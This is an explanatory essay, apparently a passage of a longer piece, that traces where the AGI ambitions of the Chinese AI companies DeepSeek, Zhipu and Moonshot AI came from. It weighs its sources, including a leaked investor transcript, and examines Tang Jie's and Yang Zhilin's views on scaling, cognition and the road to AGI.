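# The AGI missions of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and where they came from

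## The three companies, the word AGI and the question of origins

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are Chinese companies that develop large AI models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. The leaders of all three have said their company exists to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A company has an AGI mission if it states that AGI is its main purpose rather than one of several product aims. People disagree about where the three missions came from. One possible source is China's own tradition of research on general intelligence. Another is OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, which was already a famous company built around the same goal. A third is the work of writers in Britain and the United States who had argued for years that advanced AI would be the most consequential, and perhaps the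 most dangerous, technology ever made.

AGI has no agreed definition. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) collected common definitions, including the ability to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can". They objected that such definitions tie the goal too closely to the human mind. A later CSET study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds most human cognitive skills, including planning, creativity and continual learning, which means learning from experience after training has ended. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks. One imagined route to ASI is self-iteration, in which AI helps to build its own successor.

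All three companies work towards AGI through large models, the usual Chinese name for large neural networks trained on vast amounts of data. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A language model that the search company Baidu launched with a partner in 2021 had 260 billion parameters, according to Hannas and colleagues. Confidence in this method rests on the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) excerpts a leaked transcript in which, if the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in 2026 that the larger the scale, the better the result. The scaling law does not guarantee that enough scale will produce AGI, so the companies are betting that it will.

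A company with a finished model can keep the parameters private and sell access, or publish them so that others can download and run the model. Publishing them is called releasing open weights, and Chinese founders usually just say "open source". DeepSeek released its model R1 this way in January 2025, under the permissive MIT License, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

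### One Chinese term, two English meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), literally "general-purpose artificial intelligence". "General-purpose" describes the AI as a whole, whereas in the English term "general" describes the intelligence. A Chinese speaker who uses the term may be promising a machine with the full range of a human mind, or only software that is useful for many tasks.

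In January 2025 CSET published an English version of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview article about the head of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University. The translator had to choose an English term and used "general purpose AI", explaining in a footnote that Chinese writers who use the original term usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. That choice is debatable even for this article. Zhu says in it that general AI must align with human logical thinking, and he presents a test for it inspired by developmental tests for infants. Both suggest a meaning close to the one the translator set aside.

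Hannas and colleagues, who examined hundreds of Chinese documents, nevertheless came to a similar view of how the term is generally used. They found that it fits a search for more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human ability. The variant 人工通用智能, which copies the English word order, was far less common, and they suspected that the Western abbreviation had inspired it.

The ambiguity can change the meaning of a whole policy. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* treats the national AI plan of 2017 as an announcement that China intends to create AGI. If the plan means general-purpose AI instead, it is closer to ordinary industrial policy. The same ambiguity affects company news. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Zhipu on its stock-market listing, describes the company as developing "general-purpose large models" towards the ultimate goal of AGI. Zhipu already sells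 these models and hopes to reach AGI later. So when Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that about 70% of the proceeds would pay for research on general-purpose AI models, it does not mean that 70% would go to AGI in the strong sense.

Speakers often remove most of the doubt by using the English abbreviation "AGI". In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, 姚 (2026) quotes Liang as saying in 2024 that 目的地是AGI, "the destination is AGI", which is hard to read as meaning general-purpose software. Where only the Chinese term appears, the reader has to rely on what the speaker adds about human-level ability.

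### The companies and their leaders

Zhipu is the oldest of the three. It began in 2019, incubated by Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Caproasia names the professors Tang Jie and Li Juanzi as its founders. etnet's *Company Information* lists Zhang Peng as chief executive and Liu Debing as chairman. It does not list Tang on the board, although Caproasia counts him among the key controlling shareholders. The company's registered English name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its models are called GLM. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026.

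Yang Zhilin leads Moonshot AI, which he founded in Beijing in 2023 (in March, according to Turing Post). The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI* (2025) lists three co-founders, Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, all Tsinghua alumni like Yang. Yang had returned to China in 2019 with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album, which Fortune (2026) reports is Yang's favourite. Its chatbot, Kimi, appeared in October 2023, and its later models share the name.

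DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that had used AI to build an investment portfolio of 100 billion yuan (about 13.8 billion dollars), according to Baptista, in *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China’s DeepSeek*. On 14 April 2023 the fund announced a new independent research group that would "explore the essence of AGI", in the English version Baptista gives. Two days later its managing director, Lu Zhengzhe, apparently responding to suspicions of a trading scheme, insisted that the fund would not use AGI to trade stocks, since AGI was "much more useful and valuable", as Xu (2023) reported in *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*. The group was named DeepSeek in May. Its aim, according to 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, was "real human-level artificial intelligence", a phrase that is much harder to read as meaning only general-purpose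 AI. Liang, a co-founder of High-Flyer, has run DeepSeek from the start, according to Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*.

### How far to trust the sources

Company documents and signed letters are the best evidence of what a company professes, because its leaders have approved the wording and are accountable for it. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, Zhipu's board told shareholders that since 2019 the company had had one objective, "enabling machines to think like humans", and that "faith in AGI" drove it. This is firm evidence of what Zhipu wanted investors to hear in March 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2019, because the company was describing its own past. Liu Debing said much the same at the listing ceremony (China Daily, 2026), but as chairman he is not an independent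 source. High-Flyer's short post of April 2023 is better evidence of origins than a polished retrospective, because the fund wrote it at the time.

Published interviews come next. They give reasons at length, but a journalist chose the questions and cut the answers. For Liang, there is little else on the public record. 姚 calls Liang's two conversations with the Chinese outlet Waves, in May 2023 and July 2024, the most complete public text for understanding him. Many foreign readers know such interviews only in translation, such as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, an English version of an interview Yang gave in February 2024. A translation ranks below its original, especially when the argument depends on whether somebody said "AGI".

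The investor transcript ranks last. In July 2026 a 42-page PDF titled as the record of a meeting between Liang and investors spread across Chinese social media. A note in the PDF, which 姚 quotes, dates the recording to 20 May and the written version to 16 July. Speech-recognition software transcribed about three hours and 44 minutes of audio, and AI then edited the result without separating the speakers. The note warns of errors in names and numbers, and "DDCP", used as the name of a DeepSeek model, is probably a mishearing. The AI editing is a more serious problem for anyone interested in Liang's exact words because, as 姚 points out, it may have made loose talk more consistent than it was.

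李 and 温, reporters at the newspaper National Business Daily, obtained the record and checked it with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek. The institution confirmed that the meeting took place in May and called the contents true and credible. This is some evidence for the text, since an investor could well have attended the meeting. But the reporters do not name the institution, and its general assurance does not establish that all 34,000 characters are accurate.

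DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. It had not replied to National Business Daily when the paper published on 23 July, and Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, still reported no official confirmation three days later. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified it either. The business site that printed the full text, in 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), warned readers that it had not checked the original audio. In 新浪科技's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资* (2026), an unnamed DeepSeek insider called rumours that the leak had stopped a funding round "not credible", but this was not a denial that Liang had made the remarks.

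Some indirect evidence favours the transcript. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments to investors, which would be odd if the comments had been entirely invented. Bloomberg had also reported separately that he told at least one investor meeting he would pursue AGI and keep publishing open-source models. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026), from the Chinese outlet elsewhere, which had covered the meeting a month earlier, collected 52 remarks from several sources, in approximate wording. Many match the PDF, including the story of employees cheering in the company chat when Liang cut a model's price to a quarter of its previous level. This agreement would be stronger evidence if we could rule out that both versions come from the same recording. The transcript is probably accurate on the gist of what Liang told investors, but not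 reliable enough to support any conclusion that depends on a single phrase.

### Three explanations for the ambition

The ambition may have grown out of China's own research culture. If so, Chinese scientists and companies should have stated AGI aims before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and should have referred to their own teachers, problems and research programmes. Hannas and colleagues record that a national laboratory led by Baidu declared in 2017 that it would "build a research platform for general AI", and that Alibaba's research academy announced a model in June 2021 with the goal of making it the world's leading AGI model. Alibaba's Chinese phrase was 通用性的人工智能, roughly "AI of a general kind", so it is again unclear whether "AGI" is the right translation. Even a clear statement from before ChatGPT would not prove that the ambition began in China, because OpenAI opened in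 2015 and a Chinese laboratory could have imitated it long before ChatGPT.

If the founders copied OpenAI, we should find phrases borrowed from its texts, announcements that follow its successes, and a research laboratory that puts its mission above profit. The timing fits Moonshot and DeepSeek, which both appeared within five months of ChatGPT, but fits Zhipu poorly, since it was already three years old. Yet ChatGPT also made investors willing to fund ambitions that some founders already had, so Moonshot's start in 2023 is compatible with both a new idea and an old one that could finally be funded. This funding argument works less well for DeepSeek, because High-Flyer could pay for it without outside investors.

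AI risk ideas, the arguments that advanced AI could escape human control or destroy humanity, can also make people want to build it, because readers may conclude that it is possible and that whoever builds it first will matter enormously. If such ideas moved the Chinese founders, they should speak of danger, control and the stakes for humanity, or there should be a traceable chain from the arguments to them through a book, a colleague or a piece of vocabulary. One such term is "superalignment", which OpenAI coined in 2023 for the problem of keeping AI smarter than people in line with human intentions. A founder who begins to talk about danger years after starting the company has met the ideas, but they can hardly have been the reason for starting it.

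More than one of these explanations can be true, even of the same person, and a single sentence can fit several. High-Flyer's post of April 2023 promised AI that "benefits all of humanity". The phrase is very close to OpenAI's own, which suggests imitation, but it also appeals to the interests of humanity as a whole, as writers on AI risk do. OpenAI's founders had taken those writers seriously, so High-Flyer could have picked up the writers' language from OpenAI without anyone there having read about the dangers of AI.

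## Zhipu: a university laboratory that set out to make machines think like humans

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University. The group worked on academic data and on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, built AMiner, a platform for searching and analysing academic research. He described this history in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted in Beijing. He said that in about twenty years at the university he had really done two things, AMiner and large models (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

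The company kept its academic identity for years. Zixuan Li, who runs its global partnerships, explained in AI Proem's *Z.ai/ Zhipu* that it published its open models under the name THUDM, after Tsinghua's data-mining group, and took the brand name Z.ai only in 2025.

### From knowledge graphs to large models

Tang told the summit that in 2019 he and his colleagues began asking whether machines could think "even just a little bit" like humans. They founded Zhipu that year to turn the laboratory's research into a business. Their idea of thinking came partly from psychology. Tang's 2023 slide deck *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models") uses the distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, logical and deliberate.

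Tang illustrates this with a 2019 paper from the group, which worked on knowledge graphs. The paper's program, which was very different from a chatbot, has to name the director of a 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. No single passage contains the answer, so the program goes from the café to the films shot there, and from each film to its director, until it reaches Todd Phillips. Each step is a link in a small graph, so a person can check the reasoning.

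Tang dates the turn to large models to the same year, 2019. He said the laboratory was doing well internationally in knowledge graphs and in graph neural networks, which learn from linked data, but paused both and moved everyone to large models. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, remembers a slower change. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he said that the company concentrated on academic applications in its early days, and that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, made the team take notice.

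The dates of the laboratory's work fit Zhang's account better. The timeline of its language models in Dong's *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试* (2023) starts in November 2020. Tang may be remembering a decision that took a year to produce results, but nothing from 2019 confirms it.

Zhipu has offered one piece of evidence for an early plan, a diagram titled "Our Plan Since 2019". It appears in company slides from August 2023 (Zhipu AI, 2023), and Tang has shown several versions. The diagram connects unconscious learning and logical reasoning to long-term memories, much like the two systems in the psychology. But it also includes GLM-130B and ChatGLM, which appeared in 2022 and 2023. Someone at Zhipu must have updated it, and it is impossible to tell how much dates from 2019.

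### When Zhipu began to speak of AGI

The word "general" was in the models' name from the start, since GLM stands for General Language Model, but it described a training method and is no evidence of an AGI mission. GPT-type models learn to predict the next word from the words before it, while a GLM model learns to fill in blanks. The training program removes stretches of a text, and the model has to rebuild them word by word from the text on either side. The developers wanted one method that would work well for both understanding and writing text. Tang (2024) writes in *GLM* that no earlier framework had been the best at both.

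Before ChatGPT, *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the group's open model with 130 billion parameters, described Zhipu as a startup that "aims to teach machines to think like humans". The paper gives practical reasons for building the model. Most people could not get access to GPT-3, which supported only English, and the group wanted a strong model in Chinese and English that anyone could download. The slogan was still in use two weeks after ChatGPT came out, as the headline of an article of 14 December 2022 that mendicott (2022) posted in *Zhipu AI*. The article reports that Zhipu had raised several hundred million yuan in September for models of the 100-billion-parameter class.

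AGI appears clearly in Tang's 2023 deck, which he cannot have finished before 1 August, the date of a screenshot in it. One slide is titled 从认知到AGI的思考, "Thoughts on going from cognition to AGI". Another sets out a ten-year plan that ends in 通用人工智能. The Chinese term is ambiguous, but the strong meaning is hard to avoid here because Tang expects the machines to have emotions and the beginnings of consciousness by the end of the plan.

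The laboratory's stock slide on the history of large models changed as well. An earlier version from 2023, on a Tsinghua University website, presents large models as infrastructure for new AI applications. Tang kept that line in the later deck but added a heading above it crediting OpenAI with leading research on AGI. *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (Tang, 2023) has the same heading in English and adds that large language models are becoming the foundation for AGI. By 2024 Tang was putting AGI in the titles of his lectures.

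So Zhipu probably began using the term publicly in 2023, after ChatGPT. An earlier use may well turn up, since slides and papers are only a small part of what the company's staff said in public. When Zhang said in the Geopolitechs interview that AGI had been Zhipu's goal from its first day, he may therefore have been putting the older slogan into newer words. That would be reasonable up to a point, because a machine that really thought like a human would meet most definitions of AGI. But a company can adopt such a slogan without expecting to build that machine. Tang, by contrast, said at the summit that he had "happened to encounter AGI", and that it suited him because it rewards long, patient work.

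### Tang's road from perception to AGI

Tang divides the progress of AI into three stages: perception, in which machines see and hear; cognition, in which they understand and reason; and AGI. In the 2023 deck he illustrates cognition with the human brain, assigning perception and understanding to the areas for vision and language, learning and memory to the hippocampus, and working memory and reasoning to the prefrontal cortex. His ten-year plan lists abilities still to be achieved on the way to AGI and sets deadlines for them.

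| Deadline | Name of the stage | What AI should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Catching up with OpenAI | Use language, with the same functions as ChatGPT |
| Three years | Research innovation | Use tools; produce reliable and explainable content |
| Five years | Cooperation between people and AI | Reflect and make decisions; act in the physical world |
| Ten years | AGI | Express emotion; discover scientific laws; have rudimentary consciousness |

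If the plan starts in 2023, AGI is due in about 2033. In the lecture, Tang makes AGI sound like a national project as well as a company's. He lists applications in national security and ideology for the first year, and says the scientific purpose of the whole effort is to leave a Chinese voice on the road to AGI.

Consciousness is the most unusual item in the plan, since most definitions of AGI do not require it. Tang was already thinking about it before AGI entered his slides. A slide he dates to 2020 draws on global workspace theory, a psychological theory in which many unconscious processes run in parallel and consciousness makes the results of some available to all the others. In Tang's machine-learning version, conscious learning is training a model for a definite goal, and its result resembles short-term memory. Unconscious processing corresponds to large models that have learned from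 data without a specific task, and these serve as long-term memory. To work on a particular problem, the system connects the models it needs, and outside feedback adjusts the strength of the connections.

This makes consciousness a design problem for engineers. It leaves open whether such a machine would feel anything, and Tang's plan does not depend on the answer. But the slide is better evidence of an early interest in human-like minds than the "Plan Since 2019" diagram, because the slide's content fits its date.

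In 2024, Tang's *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* described the road as a series of products. It starts with a text chatbot, followed by one that also handles other media, such as images, then an assistant that operates a phone or computer, and then a robot that helps in the physical world. Along the way, AI moves from waiting for instructions to acting on its own initiative. The last step on the slide is "AGI?", with the question mark. Building a robot that can do household tasks is quite a different goal from building a machine that discovers scientific laws, and Tang does not say which would count as AGI if only one were achieved.

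His forecasts from those years are loose. In the Chinese slides of 2024, he recalls predicting in 2019 that AI would "soon" surpass people on any cognitive problem that a computational model can describe, where "soon" meant 5 to 20 years. In 2023 he gave the same range for superintelligence, AI that teaches itself and surpasses people in every respect, which would put its arrival between 2028 and 2043. The earlier date is before the one his own ten-year plan sets for AGI. Zhang remarked in the Geopolitechs interview that researchers before 1973 were also promising general AI within 20 years.

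At AGI-Next in January 2026, Tang gave few dates and spent more time on what models still lack. He compared their development to that of a child, who first memorises a great deal and then learns to reason. He thinks models are still far behind people at combining sight, sound and touch into a single perception, which he called sensory integration, and are also weak in memory and continual learning. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and humanity as a whole has a fourth, the written record. Tang said, half seriously, that knowledge he failed to get into Wikipedia would count for nothing in a hundred years. He wants future models to have all four kinds of memory.

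The last ability on his list was self-awareness. He said that researchers at the leading laboratories disagree about whether large models can have it, and that he was "somewhat supportive" of the idea. He first described a fairly concrete form of it, in which a model can explain why it produced something and what it was trying to do. He said that AI might be conscious only at "the ultimate level".

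In the talk, Tang also described a much weaker idea of superintelligence than the one in the 2024 slides. Computers store more than people, can run more complex logic and search faster, he said, and together these advantages might produce superintelligence that exceeds people "in certain areas". A chess program arguably meets that standard already. Tang also worded his hopes for 2026 modestly. He said new model designs, together with memory and continual learning, might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans", and that once AI could carry out long tasks, it would be able to do a whole job.

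### Zhang Peng's definition and timetable

Zhang prefers a definition the company can use. He told his interviewer that AGI has no authoritative meaning, and that people can very probably achieve it if they define it sensibly. He favours defining it by behaviour, in the tradition of Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its conversation. One such definition counts AI as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a wide range of abilities. This helps engineers, who can list the abilities, measure how far models fall short and decide what to build next.

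In the same interview Zhang described five levels on the way to AGI: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. Tang mentioned five layers of thinking at the summit, presumably the same ones. Zhang placed current models around the middle of the self-learning level. But the levels do not fit the behavioural definition. A model that matched the average person at every task would be AGI by that definition, but it would not have completed the levels if nobody knew whether it was conscious. Zhang did not say which of the two Zhipu would use.

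Zixuan Li, who is less senior at Zhipu, described the goal more plainly. He told AI Proem that the company was chasing "AGI, or the IQ", by which he meant models that solve very hard mathematics problems and score well on difficult benchmarks, and that it had to balance this against what customers use. Equating AGI with test scores gives him a narrower aim than a founder who hopes for machine consciousness, though both can work on the same model for years before the difference matters.

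Zhang is cautious about dates. In September 2025, a week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that ASI could arrive by the end of the decade, reporters asked Zhang for his view. He thought the concept was too vague for a timetable, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He said that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while still falling far short in many others. In effect he rejected Altman's forecast, because AI with such gaps would not be ASI in the usual sense and might not even be AGI by Zhang's own standard of average human performance.

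Zhang's commitment to AGI sounds firmer than his forecasts. TIME's *Zhang Peng* (2026) quotes a podcast from before Zhipu's stock-market listing, in which he called AGI "a marathon" and said he had never expected to reach it quickly. The host asked whether he would rather run a company that achieves AGI or one that simply makes a lot of profit. Zhang chose AGI and said he would not have to think about it. The choice was hypothetical, but his answer shows that he does not present profit as the company's main purpose. He was more flexible in the Geopolitechs interview, where he said Zhipu should keep pursuing the AGI ideal and take whatever form the market needs at the time.

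### The "Touch High" letter

In July 2026 Tang wrote to Zhipu's employees to announce the "Touch High" plan, under which the company would concentrate on AGI rather than on making money in the short term. According to The Standard, he wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure" and that AI was completing the leap from perception to cognition, with AGI as the next step. He had described the same sequence in his lectures, but in 2023 he had put AGI at the end of a ten-year plan.

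The plan has four priorities:

- **Long tasks.** AI should move from answering questions at once to managing large and complex engineering projects.
- **Autonomous agents.** AI assistants should become "digital employees" that debate, cooperate, review each other's code and allocate resources.
- **Full self-training.** AI systems should create new knowledge by training against each other.
- **Safety governance.** Safety constraints should become stronger as the models become more capable.

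TechNode, relying on the Chinese outlet LatePost, also reports that Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions, as a major direction for safety research.

Most of this continues earlier work. Tang had talked about long tasks at AGI-Next, and AI that can use a computer was part of the path he set out in 2024. He also wrote about self-training in the 2024 slides, describing an upgrade from GPT to "GPT-zero", a system that would surpass people by learning on its own. He called Zhipu's version GLM-zero. Of the four priorities, self-training is the most directly connected with superintelligence, because a system that creates its own training material no longer depends on what people already know.

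The four priorities do not include consciousness, emotion or sensory integration. Tang may still care about them, but the plan he gave his employees is about work that AI can do for long periods without help. This is closer to Zhang's behavioural definition than to the 2023 slides. It is also easier to judge, because outsiders can check whether an AI system completes a large engineering project.

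Tang seems to have thought that commercial work was taking up too much of the company's attention, and to have wanted to change the balance. The Standard describes the plan as a pivot towards AGI, but that would be wrong if AGI had been Zhipu's purpose since 2019, as Zhang maintains. The letter is good evidence of what Tang wanted employees to believe. It was not really private, because the head of research at a listed company can expect a letter to the whole staff to reach the press.

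### Did GLM-130B come a year and a half before ChatGPT?

Tang also claimed in the letter that GLM-130B came a year and a half before ChatGPT. The dates can be checked against a frank history of the project published by Zeng and colleagues. Members of the Knowledge Engineering Group came up with the idea at a brainstorming meeting in December 2021. They had no computers for it, and no organisation was willing to pay for a model that the group would then give away. When they first tried to train the model, in January 2022, they realised that they had badly underestimated the difficulty. Hardware failed at random, training runs collapsed and the software was full of bugs. On 26 April Zhipu agreed to sponsor the computing, and the final run began ten days later on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each.

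Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B* (2022), the laboratory's own announcement of the model, is dated 4 August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

| Event | Date | Time before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The group conceives the project | December 2021 | 11 to 12 months |
| First attempt at training | January 2022 | 10 to 11 months |
| Final training run begins | 6 May 2022 | Almost 7 months |
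| Final training run ends | 3 July 2022 | Almost 5 months |
| The laboratory announces the model | 4 August 2022 | Almost 4 months |

The claim is wrong on any of these dates. A year and a half before ChatGPT was the end of May 2021, about half a year before anyone proposed GLM-130B. The group's paper on the GLM training method does date from March 2021, and Zeng and colleagues mention that they built Wu Dao, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, in 2021. Tang may have meant one of these, or he may have counted from the start of the GLM work in general. If so, it would be true that the group was training large language models well before ChatGPT, but this is a more modest claim that many laboratories could make.

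The comparison is also weak because GLM-130B was a base model, which continues a text but has had no training in conversation, whereas ChatGPT was a chatbot. The fair comparison for GLM-130B is GPT-3, which the group chose as its benchmark and which came out in May 2020, more than two years earlier. GLM-130B did better than GPT-3 on many English tests, in some cases only slightly. The fair comparison for ChatGPT is ChatGLM, the chatbot that the group built on GLM-130B. According to Zhipu's slides, testing of ChatGLM began on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Tang was more candid about the order of events at the time, writing in his 2023 deck that ChatGPT showed that his group's research on large models was still a generation behind.

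## Yang Zhilin of Moonshot: AGI as the one thing worth doing for ten years

Yang Zhilin entered Tsinghua University in 2011 to study thermodynamics, switched to computer science after reading about a programmer in a Haruki Murakami novel, and joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, according to Caixin Global. Tang called him the best and most talented student he had seen in years. Tang approaches AGI by asking which abilities of the human mind machines still lack, while Yang asks how far the methods that keep improving with more computing power can go.

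### Learning to prefer scale

Yang earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University under Ruslan Salakhutdinov, then head of AI research at Apple, and William Cohen, a principal scientist at Google. He also interned at Meta and Google Brain. In an interview that Tencent News published on 29 February 2024, he said he had settled on language models in 2017. He first considered them a very important problem, and later "the only important problem". This view was unusual because engineers then used language models mainly in speech recognition, to pick the most likely of several transcriptions. Yang was interested because a model that can estimate how likely a sentence is must have learned something about the world the sentence describes.

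Yang said he learned most at Google, where at the end of 2018 he began working on language models that used the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. The main lesson was to stop what he calls 雕花, carving decorative patterns. Researchers would take a dataset of one or two million tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes, and design ever stranger networks to lower the error a little. Yang thought this missed the point. He began to judge methods by whether they were general, meaning that every problem can be put into the same form, and scalable, meaning that they improve with more computing power. He said that nobody should invent a new algorithm for a problem that scaling can solve, and that new algorithms are most valuable when they make scaling work better.

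Yang also learned at Google what to avoid. He said one group of five people would pursue its version of the idea while another five pursued theirs elsewhere, with no direction from above. He concluded that a laboratory like Google Brain could invent the transformer but not ChatGPT, and that AGI needs a new kind of company that combines research, engineering and business and does much of its planning from the top.

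Yang told this story five years later, when he was running a company that depended on scaling. His papers from 2019 support part of it. *Transformer-XL*, one of the two best known, extended the length of text that a transformer can use, as ChinaTalk notes, and handling long text later became Moonshot's first speciality. But an interest in longer texts doesn't show that he already had an AGI mission.

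Apple tried to recruit Yang, but he thought large companies were too slow at turning research into products, according to Caixin Global. He already had a start-up, Recurrent AI, which he co-founded in 2016, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). Before ChatGPT, Recurrent AI worked with Huawei on Pangu, a Chinese language model in the 100-billion-parameter class, and Yang also took part in Wu Dao, another Chinese large-model project. ChatGPT's success then made it possible to raise money and hire researchers for Moonshot.

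### The unseen side of the moon

Yang explained the company's two names in a podcast with Cao Xi, a partner at Monolith, one of Moonshot's investors. The English name stands for something ambitious and difficult, like landing on the moon. The Chinese name, "dark side of the moon", stands for the unknown. According to AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* (2025), Yang compared AGI to the moon because people usually see only the lit side.

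The comparison suits Yang, who has never said exactly what AGI is. The Chinese text of the Tencent News interview has the English letters "AGI", so he meant more than general-purpose software. But when the interviewer asked which question about the industry he would most like answered, he said he did not know the upper limit of AGI, or what kind of company and products it would lead to.

He was much surer that AGI was worth pursuing. The interviewer said that in the second half of 2023 Chinese AI companies had stopped talking about AGI and started talking about sales, and asked whether Moonshot had done the same. Yang replied that AGI was "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". He also said that AI was about 接下来十到二十年如何改变世界 (how to change the world in the next ten to twenty years), not about finding a market for a product in the next year or two. In the podcast he described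 his team as people who believe AGI is the only thing worth doing in the next decade, but he also said, more cautiously, that it "could be the most valuable endeavor" of those years. He used the stronger wording partly to set Moonshot apart from companies that had lost interest.

### Why predicting the next word should lead to AGI

Yang gave his reasons in the Tencent News interview and in another that the Chinese outlet Overseas Unicorn published eight days earlier, on 21 February 2024. His argument starts from the way a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If someone asks for the capital of China, a good model gives more than 99% to 北, the first character of "Beijing". If someone asks for a novel, it spreads the probability over many possible words. When Overseas Unicorn asked whether a statistical model could really lead to AGI, Yang answered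 that this same mechanism can handle both facts and invention.

Yang then argues that predicting well requires finding the rules behind the data. His simplest example is a sequence of numbers that rises by the same amount each time. The first two numbers determine all the others, so a model that has found the rule can reproduce the whole sequence without storing it. In this sense prediction is a form of compression. Most real data mixes rules with chance. A water glass may be red or green, but the colour does not affect its shape. A good model learns the shape and assigns probabilities to the colours.

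Yang then extends the method beyond text. He calls language a projection of the world, and if tokens can also represent images, video and computer files, the same training should produce a general model of how things happen. The last step is scaling. He said the scaling law was the only thing that had really worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. But scaling is worth the money only if the method is general. BERT, a popular language model of 2019, was not general enough because it could never write an article, however much it was scaled. He rejected diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, for the same reason.

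The argument explains why better prediction should bring some understanding, but not why it should bring enough for AGI. The scaling law predicts a model's average error, but not which abilities appear at a given level of error or whether the level needed for AGI is affordable. Yang thought true AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars because models still had to grow by two or three orders of magnitude.

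Tencent News asked Yang about an objection from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who had once written a paper with him. LeCun argued that prediction works for text because text has a limited number of symbols, but becomes unmanageable for the continuous sights and sounds of the physical world. Yang replied that modelling video is also a form of compression, not fundamentally different from predicting the next token, and that a model which compresses well enough can explain whatever can be explained. His reply does not settle whether such compression is practical, which was LeCun's point. Yang also said that nobody yet knew how to put video and language into one model.

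Yang put the chance that the scaling law would ultimately fail at "about 0". That claim has become easier to defend because he has widened the meaning of scaling. In November 2024 he told reporters that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, had room for perhaps another half a generation to one generation of models. After that, progress would depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. He called this scaling by a different method. In a 2025 interview after the release of the model Kimi K2, he accepted that scaling had hit "a data wall", according to The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, which seems to quote a machine translation. He may still be right that more computing power will keep producing better models, but he no longer expects most of the progress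 to come from pre-training on human text.

### Why long context came first

A model's context is everything it can take into account at one time, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents. Moonshot's chatbot Kimi started with room for 200,000 Chinese characters, and early in 2024 the company raised this to 2 million, according to Caixin Global. Yang told Tencent News that he had chosen long context as soon as the company existed, in February or March 2023. When asked why it was the first step of the moonshot, he said it was "very fundamental".

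He told Overseas Unicorn that his reason was historical, since every past advance in the design of language models had really been an increase in the context the models could use.

| Method | Effective context, by Yang's estimate |
|---|---|
| word2vec | About 5 words |
| Recurrent neural network | About 20 |
| LSTM, an improved recurrent network | Several dozen |
| Transformer | Several thousand |
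| Leading models in early 2024 | Hundreds of thousands |

He said that today's problems would no longer be problems with a context of a billion tokens. The table makes progress look more orderly than it was. The LSTM dates from 1997 and word2vec from 2013, so the list is not in chronological order. The transformer also succeeded partly because it can process all the words in a training text in parallel, which made very large models practical.

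Another reason comes from the history of computers. Yang sees large models as a new kind of computer, with the context as their memory. Ordinary computers began with very little memory, which grew by several orders of magnitude over the decades, and he expects context to grow in the same way. With enough context, a user could give the model everything on a hard drive. The model might then be able to work directly with raw data, without a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

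Yang also meant long context to make AI personal. Companies often adapt a model to a purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. Yang expected fine-tuning to disappear, because a model that can read its whole history with a user only has to follow the preferences and corrections already there.

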